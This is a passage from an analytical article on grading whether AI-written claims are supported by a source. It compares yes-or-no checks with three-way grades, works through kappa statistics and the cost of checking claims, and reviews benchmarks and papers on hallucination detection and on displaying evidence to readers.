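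Many yes-or-no graders can also rank claims, because they produce a score between 0 and 1. But a score of 0.5 could mean either that the claim follows by a plausible inference or that the grader couldn't make sense of the passage. The three grades are also an imperfect ranking, because they order claims by how directly the source supports them rather than by how certain they are. For example, the library's age is inferable, but it is just as certain as the library's opening date.

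Disputes over what background knowledge a reader may supply also affect published comparisons of models. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined 1,749 fact-checking items and found 159 (9.1%) ambiguous. Some were ambiguous because the verdict depends on knowledge that the document doesn't contain, such as that H₂O is water. Another 117 had the wrong label. Together, ambiguous and mislabelled items can change which models rank highest.

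### The cost of a second line

The third grade removes disagreements about convention, but graders can now disagree about a new line. Suppose two people grade the 100 claims with three grades. They agree on 88 claims, differ on eight at the line between directly derivable and inferable, and differ on four at the line between inferable and ungrounded. Merging the first two grades hides the eight disagreements and raises agreement to 96%, while merging the last two hides the four and raises it to 92%.

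Merging two of the three grades can never lower raw agreement, because graders who chose the same label still match afterwards. So a yes-or-no scheme with 96% agreement isn't necessarily more reliable than a three-way scheme with 88%. Graders who label at random would also agree more often with two labels to choose from than with three.

The table therefore also gives kappa. The calculation assumes that disagreements are equally common in both directions, so each grader uses the three grades 60, 25 and 15 times.

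| How the verdicts are scored | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate grades | 88% | 44.5% | 0.78 |
| Directly derivable against the rest | 92% | 52% | 0.83 |
| Ungrounded against the rest | 96% | 74.5% | 0.84 |
| Inferable against the rest | 88% | 62.5% | 0.68 |

All four rows use the same verdicts from the same two people. The gap between 88% and 96% is smaller in terms of kappa, at 0.78 versus 0.84. The last row merges the two extreme grades, which nobody would do in practice, to show how well the graders can tell inferable claims from all the others. They do this noticeably worse than they pick out either of the other grades.

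Even kappa values aren't comparable between schemes with different numbers of grades. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that in almost any table with three or more labels, merging one pair raises kappa and merging another pair lowers it. In one of his examples, the parents in 200 couples each chose one of three descriptions of their oldest child's personality. Kappa was 0.49 with all three descriptions, but the same answers gave 0.31, 0.52 or 0.56 depending on which two he merged.

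Warrens warns that a rise in agreement after merging two labels may simply mean that people easily confuse them. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) similarly takes such a rise as a sign of which label was hardest to agree on. Its annotators looked for enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or the conclusion unstated. Reducing three labels to two raised pooled agreement from 0.453 to 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows more than two annotators. The number of labels mattered much less than who did the labelling. Three-label agreement ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, and the make-up of the group accounted for most of that variation. If two grading schemes are tested on different people, the difference between the groups could easily affect agreement more than the difference between the schemes.

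### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. If one grader calls a claim directly derivable and the other calls it ungrounded, that counts the same as a disagreement between neighbouring grades. Weighted kappa charges more for the wider gap:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreements between neighbouring grades get a weight of 1, and those between opposite ends get 2 in the linear version and 4 in the quadratic version. The two graders above disagree on 12% of claims, always between neighbours, so observed disagreement is 0.12 in every version. Chance disagreement is 0.555 without weights, 0.735 with linear weights and 1.095 with quadratic weights. The kappas are therefore 0.78, 0.84 and 0.89.

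If the twelve disagreements were all between directly derivable and ungrounded, and each grader still used the grades 60, 25 and 15 times, ordinary kappa would stay at 0.78, but linear weighted kappa would fall to 0.67 and quadratic weighted kappa to 0.56. The weighted versions are more useful to a team that cares whether its graders mistake ungrounded claims for directly derivable ones.

The linear version has another convenient property. Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, shows that it is a weighted average of the kappas from the two sensible ways of collapsing three ordered grades. Here those are 0.83 and 0.84. It therefore summarises how well the graders would agree under either convention, without choosing between them. (Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, covers longer scales too.)

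The 2013 paper also concludes that the different versions can't share one set of benchmarks for a "good" value. Readers need to know which weights a study used to interpret a reported kappa of 0.89. Publishing the full three-by-three table of verdicts is probably safest, because anyone can calculate all of these numbers from it.

### Two grades can't be turned back into three

A team that stores three grades can later convert them to yes-or-no results, counting inferable claims as grounded or ungrounded as the reader prefers, but it can't recover the three grades from yes-or-no results alone. For example, if a lenient check that accepts inferable claims passes 85 claims, anywhere from none to all of them could be stated directly in the source.

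Guerdan and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare asking raters to pick one answer with asking them to mark every answer that seems reasonable. When the only answers are yes and no, and a rater finds both reasonable, forcing a choice loses that information. Adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it in exactly those cases preserves it. They show that without such an option, nobody can recover the fuller judgments from the forced answers, even if raters never make a careless mistake.

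Making up for the lost information takes more ratings. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on the complete question was as good for choosing a model grader as three ratings per item on the incomplete one.

This result applies only partly to grounding, because "maybe" means that both answers are reasonable, while "inferable" describes how the source supports the claim. The claim about the ruined books is a "maybe" if the rater's instructions don't mention inference. If the instructions say whether inferences count as grounded, only one answer is reasonable, and the yes-or-no check doesn't need a third option. A third grade should therefore improve verdicts less for a team that already has a clear rule about inferences.

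Anyone who collapses the grades also has to say how, since there is no standard rule. *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (2024) first had annotators choose between "support", "irrelevant" and "contradict", then added "partially support" and "partially contradict" because they got stuck on claims that the text only partly supported. For the analysis, it merged "partially support" with "support". LLM-AggreFact, the collection of human-labelled datasets, does the opposite and counts partly supported claims as negative, according to Zhang and colleagues.

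A grader also has to be able to follow the rule without knowing the right answer. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested model graders on whether AI agents had called software tools correctly, with verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1. To produce a binary score, it changed each 0.5 to match the result of an automatic check, so a 0.5 always counted as correct. The rankings of graders under the two scoring methods were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03. The paper recommends keeping three levels because the middle verdict carries information. That may be true, but counting every 0.5 as correct would scramble the ranking even if the middle verdicts were noise.

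### Collapsing compared with asking

Suppose a team has a model grade claims three ways, then merges two of the grades and finds that the model agrees with people much more often. Only the scoring changed, because the model answered only the three-way question. The team therefore can't tell from the higher agreement whether that question improved the model's judgment or whether a yes-or-no question would have been better.

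*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that model graders agreed better with people when scores had two grades instead of three. The graders decided whether long research reports satisfied each of 2,593 criteria fully, partially or not at all. For the binary scores, the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Agreement was measured by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the labels. It rose from 0.53–0.57 with three grades to 0.72–0.76 with two. The researchers concluded that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

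Much of that rise comes from having fewer labels. A grader that guessed at random, using each label as often as people do, would score about 0.33 with three labels and 0.50 with two. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, the average rises from about 0.32 to 0.46. This remaining improvement suggests that many disagreements were between "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", the labels that the researchers merged. Their remark about discriminative power has some support, since the three AI systems they tested ranked in the same order with either set of labels. But no grader in this comparison answered a yes-or-no question, so the comparison can't show how well such a question works.

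*CHORD* (2026) also merges labels after grading. Its model grader sorts answers into correct, hallucination and abstention, then combines correct answers with abstentions. The paper defends the third label by arguing that a grader with only two would more often mistake an honest "I don't know" for a factual error.

A third label could also help with inferences. With only two labels, a grader may fail the claim about the library's age because the number 26 isn't in the source. With a label for inferences, it can note that the number is missing and still pass the claim. But a grader might also use the middle label for anything difficult, including some invented claims, which would then pass if that label counts as grounded.

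Only an experiment can settle which effect is larger. The same model has to grade the same claims against the same sources in two runs, once with a yes-or-no question and once with the three-way question. Before seeing any results, the researchers decide how to convert the three grades to yes or no. They compare both sets of verdicts with yes-or-no labels from people who applied the same convention and saw neither run.

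Three-way instructions have to explain what an inference is, and yes-or-no instructions often don't, so if the three-way run does better, the explanation may be the reason. Valjakka and colleagues faced this problem when they compared two prompts that differed in both labelling criterion and structure, so they ran a separate factorial control, an experiment that varies the two independently. The equivalent here would have four versions, with two or three possible answers, each with and without an explanation of inference. A fifth version could ask for a yes-or-no verdict after the grader has written down any premise it had to add. If that did as well as the three-way question, the benefit would come from the reasoning and not from the extra label.

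Both runs cover the same claims, so they should be compared claim by claim. McNemar's test, which Valjakka and colleagues used, uses only the claims that one run got right and the other got wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, both runs are right on 850 and both are wrong on 80. The three-way run alone is right on 45, and the yes-or-no run alone on 25. Accuracy is then 89.5% for the three-way run and 87.5% for the yes-or-no run, and a split at least as uneven as 45 to 25 would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The test assumes that claims are independent, which claims from one document often aren't, so a careful study would also resample whole documents and check whether the result holds.

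There is good reason to expect the choice of grading scale to affect the ratings. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had people and models rate the same material on three scales. They agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10, so adding options can also reduce agreement. *AmbiFC* (2021), a study of fact-checking, found no significant difference in final accuracy between selecting evidence with two labels and with three.

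### When the extra grade changes a decision

A more precise measurement is only worth paying for if someone acts on it. Take an editor who can publish a claim as it stands or check it by hand first. A check costs *c* and always catches a false claim. Publishing a false claim costs *L*. If a share *p* of the claims with a given grade are false, publishing one of them unchecked costs *pL* on average. The editor should check the claim when *pL* is greater than *c*, or in other words when

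p > c / L

The third grade changes the decision only if it moves some claims across that threshold. Suppose that 1% of directly derivable claims, 10% of inferable claims and 50% of ungrounded claims are false, and that checking a claim costs £1. The table shows the average cost for the 100 claims when the editor follows the rule with each kind of grading.

| Grading | A false claim costs £20 (threshold 5%) | A false claim costs £5 (threshold 20%) |
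|---|---|---|
| Lenient yes-or-no check | £77.00 | £30.50 |
| Strict yes-or-no check | £52.00 | £43.00 |
| Three grades | £52.00 | £30.50 |

The lenient check does badly when the stakes are higher because it groups the inferable claims with the stated ones. Only 3.6% of the combined group are false, so the editor publishes all 85 claims unchecked. The strict check does badly when the stakes are lower. It groups the inferable claims with the ungrounded ones, and 25% of that group are false, so the editor spends £25 checking inferences that weren't worth checking.

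In each column, though, one of the yes-or-no checks does exactly as well as the three grades. An editor who knows the threshold in advance and has only two options can choose the right check and ignore the third grade. The strict check is enough if the threshold lies between the error rates of directly derivable and inferable claims, and the lenient check is enough if it lies between those of inferable and ungrounded claims.

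The third grade is useful when a single convention can't serve everyone. If the same 100 claims go to one editor with high stakes and another with low stakes, the strict check costs them £95 in total, the lenient check £107.50 and the three grades £82.50, so three-way grading saves up to £12.50 compared with the better yes-or-no check. It can also help when there is a third option for a claim, such as publishing it with a note that it is an inference.

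The error rates in this calculation have to come from claims graded by the actual grader, including those it graded wrongly. If it assigns the middle grade so carelessly that the claims it grades as inferable are false exactly as often as those it grades as directly derivable, no threshold can fall between the two rates, and separating the two grades has no benefit.

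## How are the grades assigned, turned into a score and shown to readers?

A model grader needs the source, a claim and written definitions of the grades. It should also copy the words it relies on and write down any step of reasoning before it chooses a grade. The order matters because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the grade can't change it. The output format in *WinSyn* puts each claim's verdict before the reason. Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues (2025), in *HalluTree*, instead tell their grader: "Do not decide until after you have reasoned." The order probably matters less for models that reason privately before they answer.

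### A specimen rubric

This short rubric for the Harlow Street library text asks its questions in roughly the same order as VeriGray's decision tree.

> You will receive a source about a library and one claim. Judge the claim only against the source, even if you believe the source is wrong.
>
> 1. Copy the words in the source most relevant to the claim. If there are none, write "none".
> 2. Write what a reader must add to those words to reach the claim, such as a calculation or a general fact. If the words already state the claim, write "nothing". You may use facts that most adults know, such as what water does to paper. Do not use outside information about this library, its staff or its building.
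> 3. Decide whether the source and your addition make the claim certain, very likely or only possible.
> 4. Choose a grade. *Directly derivable*: the source states the claim, in the same words or in a paraphrase. *Inferable*: the source does not state the claim, but the source and your addition make it certain or very likely. *Ungrounded*: anything else, including a claim the source contradicts.
>
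> If one part of the source supports the claim and another contradicts it, copy both and choose *ungrounded*.
>
> Examples: "The basement flooded in June 2024" is directly derivable. "The library was closed in July 2024" is inferable. "The library now keeps its children's books upstairs" is ungrounded.

The examples are not among the six claims, so the grader can't simply copy their grades. A careful grader's records for the six would look like this:

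| Claim | Words copied from the source | What the reader adds | Strength | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened in March 1998 | "opened in March 1998" | Nothing | Certain | Directly derivable |
| 2. Repair bill of £60,000 | "repairs that cost £60,000" | Nothing | Certain | Directly derivable |
| 3. 26 years old when the pipe burst | "opened in March 1998"; "In June 2024 a pipe burst" | 2024 − 1998 = 26, and June comes after March | Certain | Inferable |
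| 4. Flood ruined some children's books | "where the library kept its children's books"; "stood a metre deep for two days" | Water ruins paper | Very likely | Inferable |
| 5. Pipe burst because it was old | "In June 2024 a pipe burst" | Old pipes sometimes burst | Possible | Ungrounded |
| 6. Director resigned after the flood | None | No general fact helps | Possible | Ungrounded |

An ordinary program can check parts of these records, such as whether the copied words appear in the source. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) used the same kind of text matching in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* to link quotations in AI-written answers to their sources. A program can also send back records that contradict themselves, such as a claim graded inferable with nothing added.

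These checks can't detect unsound reasoning. A grader could write "old pipes usually burst because of their age" for claim 5, call the claim very likely and pass every automatic check, so a person still has to read what the grader added.

### Sorting claims before checking them

HalluTree, a system by Oomen and colleagues, checks different kinds of claims in different ways. GPT-4o first splits a summary into claims, roughly one per sentence, and sorts them into three types. A claim is extractive if words in the source directly support or refute it. It is inferential if it concerns the source's subject but no words directly support or refute it. Opinions and general truths about other subjects, such as "Burst pipes often flood basements", are unverifiable, and HalluTree drops them.

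HalluTree assigns these types before it checks for support, so they aren't grades. "The library reopened in October 2024" is extractive because the source gives a reopening date, even though it's a different one. The claim that the director resigned is inferential because nothing in the source bears on it. To get the three grades, a team would have to combine the type with the result of the check. An extractive claim that passes is directly derivable, an inferential claim that passes is inferable, and a claim that fails is ungrounded. HalluTree itself gives only a yes-or-no verdict on the whole summary, which passes if every checked claim passes.

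Extractive claims go to two small models built to detect unsupported text, LettuceDetect and MiniCheck-FT5. A claim fails only if both reject it.

For an inferential claim, GPT-4o lists facts that might connect the source to the claim. It can use evidence from the source and elementary background knowledge, but not outside facts about the source's subject, so it couldn't use the newspaper report about the library's director. GPT-4o then judges whether the facts support the claim, writes the argument out as numbered premises and steps (a "natural program"), and checks each step. If it finds a mistake, it corrects its verdict.

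One claim was that SriLankan Airlines flies only Airbus aircraft, apart from its discontinued air taxis. The source said the airline had abandoned the air taxis but gave no details of its current fleet. The natural program listed both points as premises and rejected the claim, so someone who disagreed would know which premise to challenge.

Oomen and colleagues tested HalluTree on five of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Its balanced accuracy averaged 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for GPT-4o when asked directly for a yes-or-no verdict. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a single model trained for yes-or-no checks, averaged 76.1%. HalluTree had the best score on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, but it led by only 0.7 points on 358 examples.

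They also ran HalluTree without the sorting step, so every claim was checked the same way. The table lists the datasets by their share of inferential claims.

| Dataset | Inferential claims | With sorting | All treated as extractive | All treated as inferential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2.1% | 68.5% | 58.4% | 63.0% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 14.4% | 66.4% | 57.8% | 65.8% |
| TofuEval-MeetingB | 18.8% | 79.8% | 68.6% | 79.2% |
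| AggreFact-XSum | 49.6% | 74.5% | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| WiCE | 58.0% | 83.7% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Average | | 74.6% | 67.2% | 72.6% |

Sorting the claims helped on every dataset. Treating every claim as extractive lowered scores by 9 to 11 points on the three datasets with the fewest inferential claims, but by only about 3.5 points on the other two. This contradicts the explanation given by Oomen and colleagues, who write that this approach does badly on datasets with many inferences.

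One possible explanation is that HalluTree's inferential type includes invented claims. If nearly every claim in a dataset restates the source, the few inferential claims may be mostly invented, and the two small models may miss them because both must reject a claim for it to fail. Sorting would then help mainly because suspicious claims get a stricter check, not because valid inferences are handled better.

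The extractive path is also a weak baseline, which makes HalluTree's gain over it look larger. That path averaged 67.2%, less than either of its two models scored alone (68.1% and 73.5%). HalluTree scored 1.1 points higher than the better model, and it needed several calls to GPT-4o.

### What half credit hides

The simplest way to turn three labels into a score is to give half credit to the middle one. *WinSyn* scores answers to workplace questions like this:

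score = (supported claims + 0.5 × partially supported claims) ÷ all claims

Its middle label is for claims with related but incomplete evidence, rather than claims that can be inferred from the evidence. A team could still apply the same formula to the three grades, giving 1 point for a directly derivable claim, 0.5 for an inferable one and 0 for an ungrounded one.

Suppose one answer has eight directly derivable claims and two ungrounded ones, and another has six directly derivable claims and four inferable ones. Both score 0.8, the first from (8 + 0) / 10 and the second from (6 + 2) / 10. Someone who relies on the first answer will believe two claims without adequate support, while the second answer has no such claims.

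Replacing two inferable claims with one directly derivable claim and one ungrounded claim leaves the score unchanged. The six claims about the library score 0.5, and so would three directly derivable claims and three ungrounded ones.

Published averages have the same problem. One system tested in *WinSyn* had an average faithfulness score of 0.928 on one dataset. If every answer had the same number of claims, that score could mean that 7.2% of claims were unsupported and the rest fully supported, or that 14.4% were partially supported and the rest fully supported.

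Half credit is also hard to justify for inferences as certain as the one about the library's age. It is better to report the share of claims with each grade, such as 80% directly derivable, 0% inferable and 20% ungrounded for the first answer, and 60%, 40% and 0% for the second.

### GSAR's weights and thresholds

In *GSAR*, Kamelhar (2026) proposes a more elaborate score for AI agents that investigate computer failures. The agents' reports mix observations, such as a processor's load at a given time, with guesses about what went wrong. Kamelhar wanted the score to reflect that difference and to determine what the agents do next.

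A model grader gives each claim two labels, a status and a type of evidence. The status can be grounded, ungrounded, contradicted or complementary. A complementary claim offers another valid explanation that doesn't conflict with the rest. "Inference" is one of the eight types of evidence, so an inference can have any status.

Each type has a weight. A direct match with a software tool's output gets 1.00, specific data 0.95, a complementary finding 0.85, negative evidence (such as the absence of an error message) 0.70 and an inference 0.60. The other three types have weights from 0.60 to 0.90. Kamelhar presents these numbers as expert judgment and recommends adjusting them using 100 to 200 examples graded by people.

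The score is

S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

where *G*, *U*, *X* and *K* are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims. The contradiction penalty *ρ* is 0.5 by default.

If the score is at least 0.80, the system sends the report on. If the score is at least 0.65 but below 0.80, it rewrites the report using the same evidence. Below 0.65, it makes a new plan and gathers more evidence, which typically uses ten to a hundred times as many resources as rewriting. After two new plans, it stops and marks the report as degraded.

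Kamelhar gives this example:

| Claim | Status | Type of evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor use reached 97% at 14:02 | Grounded | Tool match | 1.00 |
| Requests fell at the same time | Grounded | Specific data | 0.95 |
| A runaway background job is the likely cause | Ungrounded | Inference | 0.60 |
| A regional network problem is also plausible | Complementary | Complementary finding | 0.85 |
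| The overload was brief | Contradicted | Inference | 0.60 |

The score is 2.80 / 3.70, or about 0.76, so the system rewrites the report. If the rewrite removes only the contradicted claim, the score rises to 2.80 / 3.40, or about 0.82. The system then sends on the report, which still contains the unsupported guess about a background job.

The formula has other odd results. The penalty for a contradicted claim is half that for an ungrounded claim of the same type. The score would have been 0.70 instead of 0.76 if the source had not included the duration of the overload, rather than contradicting the claim about it. The lower weight for inferences also reduces the penalty for unsupported ones, and it has no effect if every claim is grounded, because the same weights appear in the numerator and denominator.

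The next table compares GSAR with half credit. For GSAR, directly derivable claims have a weight of 1.00, while inferable and ungrounded claims both count as inferences and have a weight of 0.60.

| Ten claims | Half credit | GSAR |
|---|---|---|
| 8 directly derivable, 2 ungrounded | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 6 directly derivable, 4 inferable | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 10 inferable | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Unlike half credit, GSAR gives the first two answers different scores. But it gives a perfect score to an answer made entirely of inferences, so readers can't tell from the score how much of an answer the source states.

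### What GSAR's tests measured

Kamelhar tested GSAR on claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. In the harder tests, a model wrote a short summary about each claim. Its instructions were to include something the evidence supported, a plausible inference and a confident overreach. Kamelhar then removed features of the scoring one at a time. These are the results for 1,000 summaries per grader:

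| Version of GSAR | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version: summaries sent on | 63.1% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| No complementary status: change in summaries sent on | −26.1 points | −3.1 points | −6.8 points |
| No penalty for contradictions: change in summaries sent on | +14.2 points | +9.3 points | +8.5 points |
| Equal weights: change in average score | −0.043 | −0.082 | −0.081 |

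Kamelhar also removed the option of rewriting, which sent another 283 to 455 summaries per 1,000 to the resource-intensive step of making a new plan, because that was the only option left for them.

None of these figures measures accuracy. Every summary was supposed to contain an overreach, so the simpler version, without the complementary status, may have been right to pass fewer of them, though Kamelhar treats this as a weakness. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the full version passed 63.1% of the summaries unchanged. Equal weights lower the average score partly because they penalize an unsupported inference as much as any other unsupported claim, which could well be an improvement.

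The effect of the complementary status also varied between runs. When Opus 4.7 graded single claims rather than summaries, removing that status cut the number of claims sent on from 100 to 18 out of 200. In a later run with 1,000 claims, the share sent on fell by only about 2 percentage points.

Kamelhar checked the scores against a separate grader, but not against people. Opus 4.7 rated the faithfulness of 50 items from each of two sets that GPT-5.4 had graded. Its ratings had a rank correlation with GSAR's scores of 0.53 for single claims, but −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.02) for the summaries with planted overreach. The score therefore showed no sign of identifying the more faithful summaries in the setting closest to its intended use.

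Simpler checks also caught more contradictions. On 200 FEVER claims, with GPT-5.4 as the grader, RAGAS, which measures the share of supported statements, caught 63% of the contradicted claims and GSAR caught 24%. Part of the gap is because Kamelhar counted any low RAGAS score as a catch but required GSAR to label the claim "contradicted", not just "ungrounded".

GSAR's record-keeping is more convincing than its formula. A program calculates the score from the labels and ignores the overall score that the grader also gives. Kamelhar recommends storing all the labels, which lets a team change the weights without grading everything again. Stored labels also helped Kamelhar discover that four runs had switched from model graders to a simple set of rules after a login problem. Their matching results could have been mistaken for agreement between models.

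### Showing the grades to readers

Readers may need more help with inferences than with quotations. Worledge and colleagues asked 31 people to check sentences in AI-written answers against the passages they cited. Some answers quoted their sources, others paraphrased them, and "entailed" answers could leave out details and draw conclusions. For example, one question was whether two films had directors from the same country. The entailed answer began with "No" and gave the directors' nationalities, while the paraphrased answer described each film and director but left readers to draw the conclusion.

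People took over 40% longer to check paraphrases than quotations, and longer still as the answers moved further from the wording of the sources. Cited sentences in entailed answers relied on an average of 1.9 citations, compared with 1.2 in quoted answers. But people found entailed answers more useful than paraphrases, so avoiding inferences altogether would make answers less useful.

A display for inferable claims should therefore include every passage the inference needs and the step that connects them. For the library's age, that means both dates and the subtraction. Worledge and colleagues didn't test such a display or show participants labels for the kind of support each claim had.

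In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to show support and contradiction separately. Their system, eTracer, links each sentence of an answer to the sentences in the source documents that support or contradict it. They pre-registered the study, publishing their hypotheses and main comparison in advance.

Thirty people each read 15 short answers and decided whether to cite each sentence as it stood. Of the 35 sentences, they should have accepted the 15 that the documents supported and did not contradict, and rejected the 20 that the documents both supported and contradicted. Each person used three displays, with different answers in each.

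| Display | Supported sentences accepted | Contradicted sentences rejected | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without highlights | 73.0% | 27.9% | 114 seconds |
| Supporting passages in green | 77.6% | 23.4% | 91 seconds |
| Supporting passages in green, contradicting ones in red | 85.8% | 51.9% | 117 seconds |

Adding the red highlights raised the share of contradicted sentences that people rejected from 23.4% to 51.9%. This was the main comparison, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0003). The differences in how often people accepted supported sentences were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

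Chu and colleagues also suggest that green highlights alone create a "false-completeness bias", in which readers assume they have seen all the relevant evidence and overlook conflicts. The idea is plausible but lacks firm evidence. People rejected fewer contradicted sentences with green highlights than with none, though the difference was small and could easily be chance (p = 0.135), and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

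Red highlights may help readers less in practice than they did in the study, where human annotators made them. A real system would sometimes mark the wrong passage. Even with the annotators' highlights, participants accepted almost half of the contradicted sentences.

The study tests contradiction labels but not inference labels. A red highlight gives readers a clear reason to reject a sentence, but readers told that a claim is inferred must still decide whether the inference is sound. A brief search found no user study of inference labels, though one may exist.

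*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a related display with 26 people, an interface that connected claims in AI-written answers about research papers to evidence. Participants reported less trust in the language model than with an ordinary interface, but there was no significant change in how much they relied on its text. One explanation in the paper is that learning the new interface took attention away from the writing task. A study that only asks readers whether they trust an answer could therefore miss whether a label changes what they do.

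*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) compares a count such as "5/5 Claims Verified" with a banner that discloses AI use. Like a yes-or-no verdict, the count doesn't show which claims are inferences.

A test of an inference label could reuse Chu and colleagues' design. Participants would see sound and weak inferences, with and without the label, and decide which to cite. The label would be useful if it led them to reject more of the weak inferences but not more of the sound ones.

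## Does finer grading beat a yes-or-no check on the same claims?

Finer grading probably doesn't give a better yes-or-no verdict. Only one published experiment seems to come close to testing this on ordinary text, and its grader did slightly worse with three labels than with two. Finer grades look more useful for deciding which claims to accept without a further check. The evidence for that comes mainly from VeriGray, the benchmark that labels inferences by whether a reader needs outside knowledge.

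### VeriGray's sentences and labels

VeriGray contains 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Its source documents come from FaithBench, whose makers chose articles that automatic detectors disagreed on, so the test is harder than ordinary summarisation. The VeriGray researchers dropped documents that contradicted themselves or were less than twice as long as their summaries. They kept the existing summaries of the remaining documents and added new ones by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B.

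Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences, after studying examples and passing a quiz. Their software highlighted the passages most likely to be relevant and rejected any label that conflicted with the annotator's answers to the intermediate questions. A second annotator then reviewed each label. Finally, five models graded every sentence not labelled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, and the annotators rechecked any label that differed from a model's grade.

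These reviews probably caught many mistakes, but they don't show how often two people would independently choose the same label. GPT-5 was one of the five models, so it influenced which labels the annotators reconsidered. That may have slightly raised its score when the researchers later tested it as a grader.

| VeriGray label | Share of sentences | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | 61% | Directly derivable |
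| Implicitly-Supported | 13% | Inferable |
| Out-Dependent | 9% | Inferable |
| Fabricated | 12% | Ungrounded |
| Contradicting | About 3% | Ungrounded |
| Ambiguous | Under 1% | None |

The few remaining sentences state no fact. These figures from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* imply that a yes-or-no check would reject about 15% of sentences if it accepted every inference and about 37% if it accepted none.

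GPT-5's error rate depends heavily on how a yes-or-no check treats Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences. Only 6% of the sentences in its summaries were fabricated or contradicted the document, but another 16% fell into those two categories. Its error rate is therefore 6% if the check passes them and 22% if it fails them. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, 32% of sentences were fabricated or contradicted the document, so its error rate is high either way.

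### How well the graders did

The researchers gave general-purpose models the definitions of VeriGray's seven labels and asked them to choose one for each sentence. They also tested specialised detectors with fewer labels. To compare them all, they merged each grader's answers into "faithful" and "unfaithful". Recall, precision and F1 in the table refer to the "unfaithful" label.

| Grader | Labels to choose from | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Ranking loss |
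|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | 7 | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% | 70.4% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% | 66.3% | 33.4% |
| Lynx 70B | 2 | 66.1% | 38.7% | 54.2% | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 2 | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% | 35.1% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 90.1% | 34.5% | 44.3% |
| ANAH-v2 | 3 | 53.3% | 11.7% | 31.0% | 16.9% | 46.8% |

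The best graders chose from seven labels, but they were also the strongest models. DeepSeek-V3 chose from the same seven labels and did worse than Lynx, which had two. None of the general-purpose models were tested with a yes-or-no question on these sentences, so we can't tell from the scores whether the extra labels helped any of them.

Balanced accuracy, recall, precision and F1 also leave out the most disputed sentences. Before calculating these scores, the researchers removed every sentence that people had labelled Out-Dependent, Ambiguous or No-Fact, which left about 89% of the sentences. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors that follow different conventions about outside knowledge, but GPT-5's 83.6% does not measure how well it handles the cases that led the researchers to build VeriGray.

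Every general-purpose model had low recall on the Out-Dependent sentences, and GPT-5 mostly mistook them for faithful ones. Merging the labels into yes or no removes most of those mistakes if the check accepts outside knowledge. If it doesn't, they become false passes.

With snippets from web pages, GPT-5's "Out-Dependent" verdicts were right more often, but it did not find a larger share of the Out-Dependent sentences. It received the three most relevant snippets from pages that annotators had saved while labelling, which were much more likely to contain the missing fact than the results of an ordinary web search. GPT-5 may have used outside knowledge without detecting it, in which case nothing would have prompted it to use the snippets.

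### Ranking loss

The last column of the table uses a measure that keeps the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences. Ranking loss takes every pair of sentences with different human labels and asks whether the grader put them in the right order, from Explicitly-Supported at the top to Contradicting at the bottom:

ranking loss = (pairs in the wrong order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs with different human labels

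A perfect ranking scores 0%, and a grader that gives every sentence the same verdict scores 50%.

A grader with only two verdicts can't reach zero loss, because it has to tie some sentences that people labelled differently. In 100 sentences with VeriGray's mix of labels, about 2,790 pairs have different labels. A flawless faithful-or-unfaithful grader ties all 793 pairs of an Explicitly-Supported and an Implicitly-Supported sentence (61 × 13). It also ties about 183 pairs of differently labelled sentences that it marks unfaithful, such as a fabrication and a contradiction. Each tie counts as half an error, so the minimum loss is about 17.5% (half of 976, divided by 2,790).

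GPT-5's loss of 31.9% is therefore better than it looks. It is a little over halfway from the 50% of an uninformative grader to the lowest loss any grader could achieve with that pair of verdicts.

The minimum loss depends on where the grader sets its cutoff. A flawless check that passed only Explicitly-Supported sentences would have a loss of about 9%, compared with about 3% for a flawless grader with the three grades. A real grader's mistakes with the middle grade could easily add more loss than having that grade removes.

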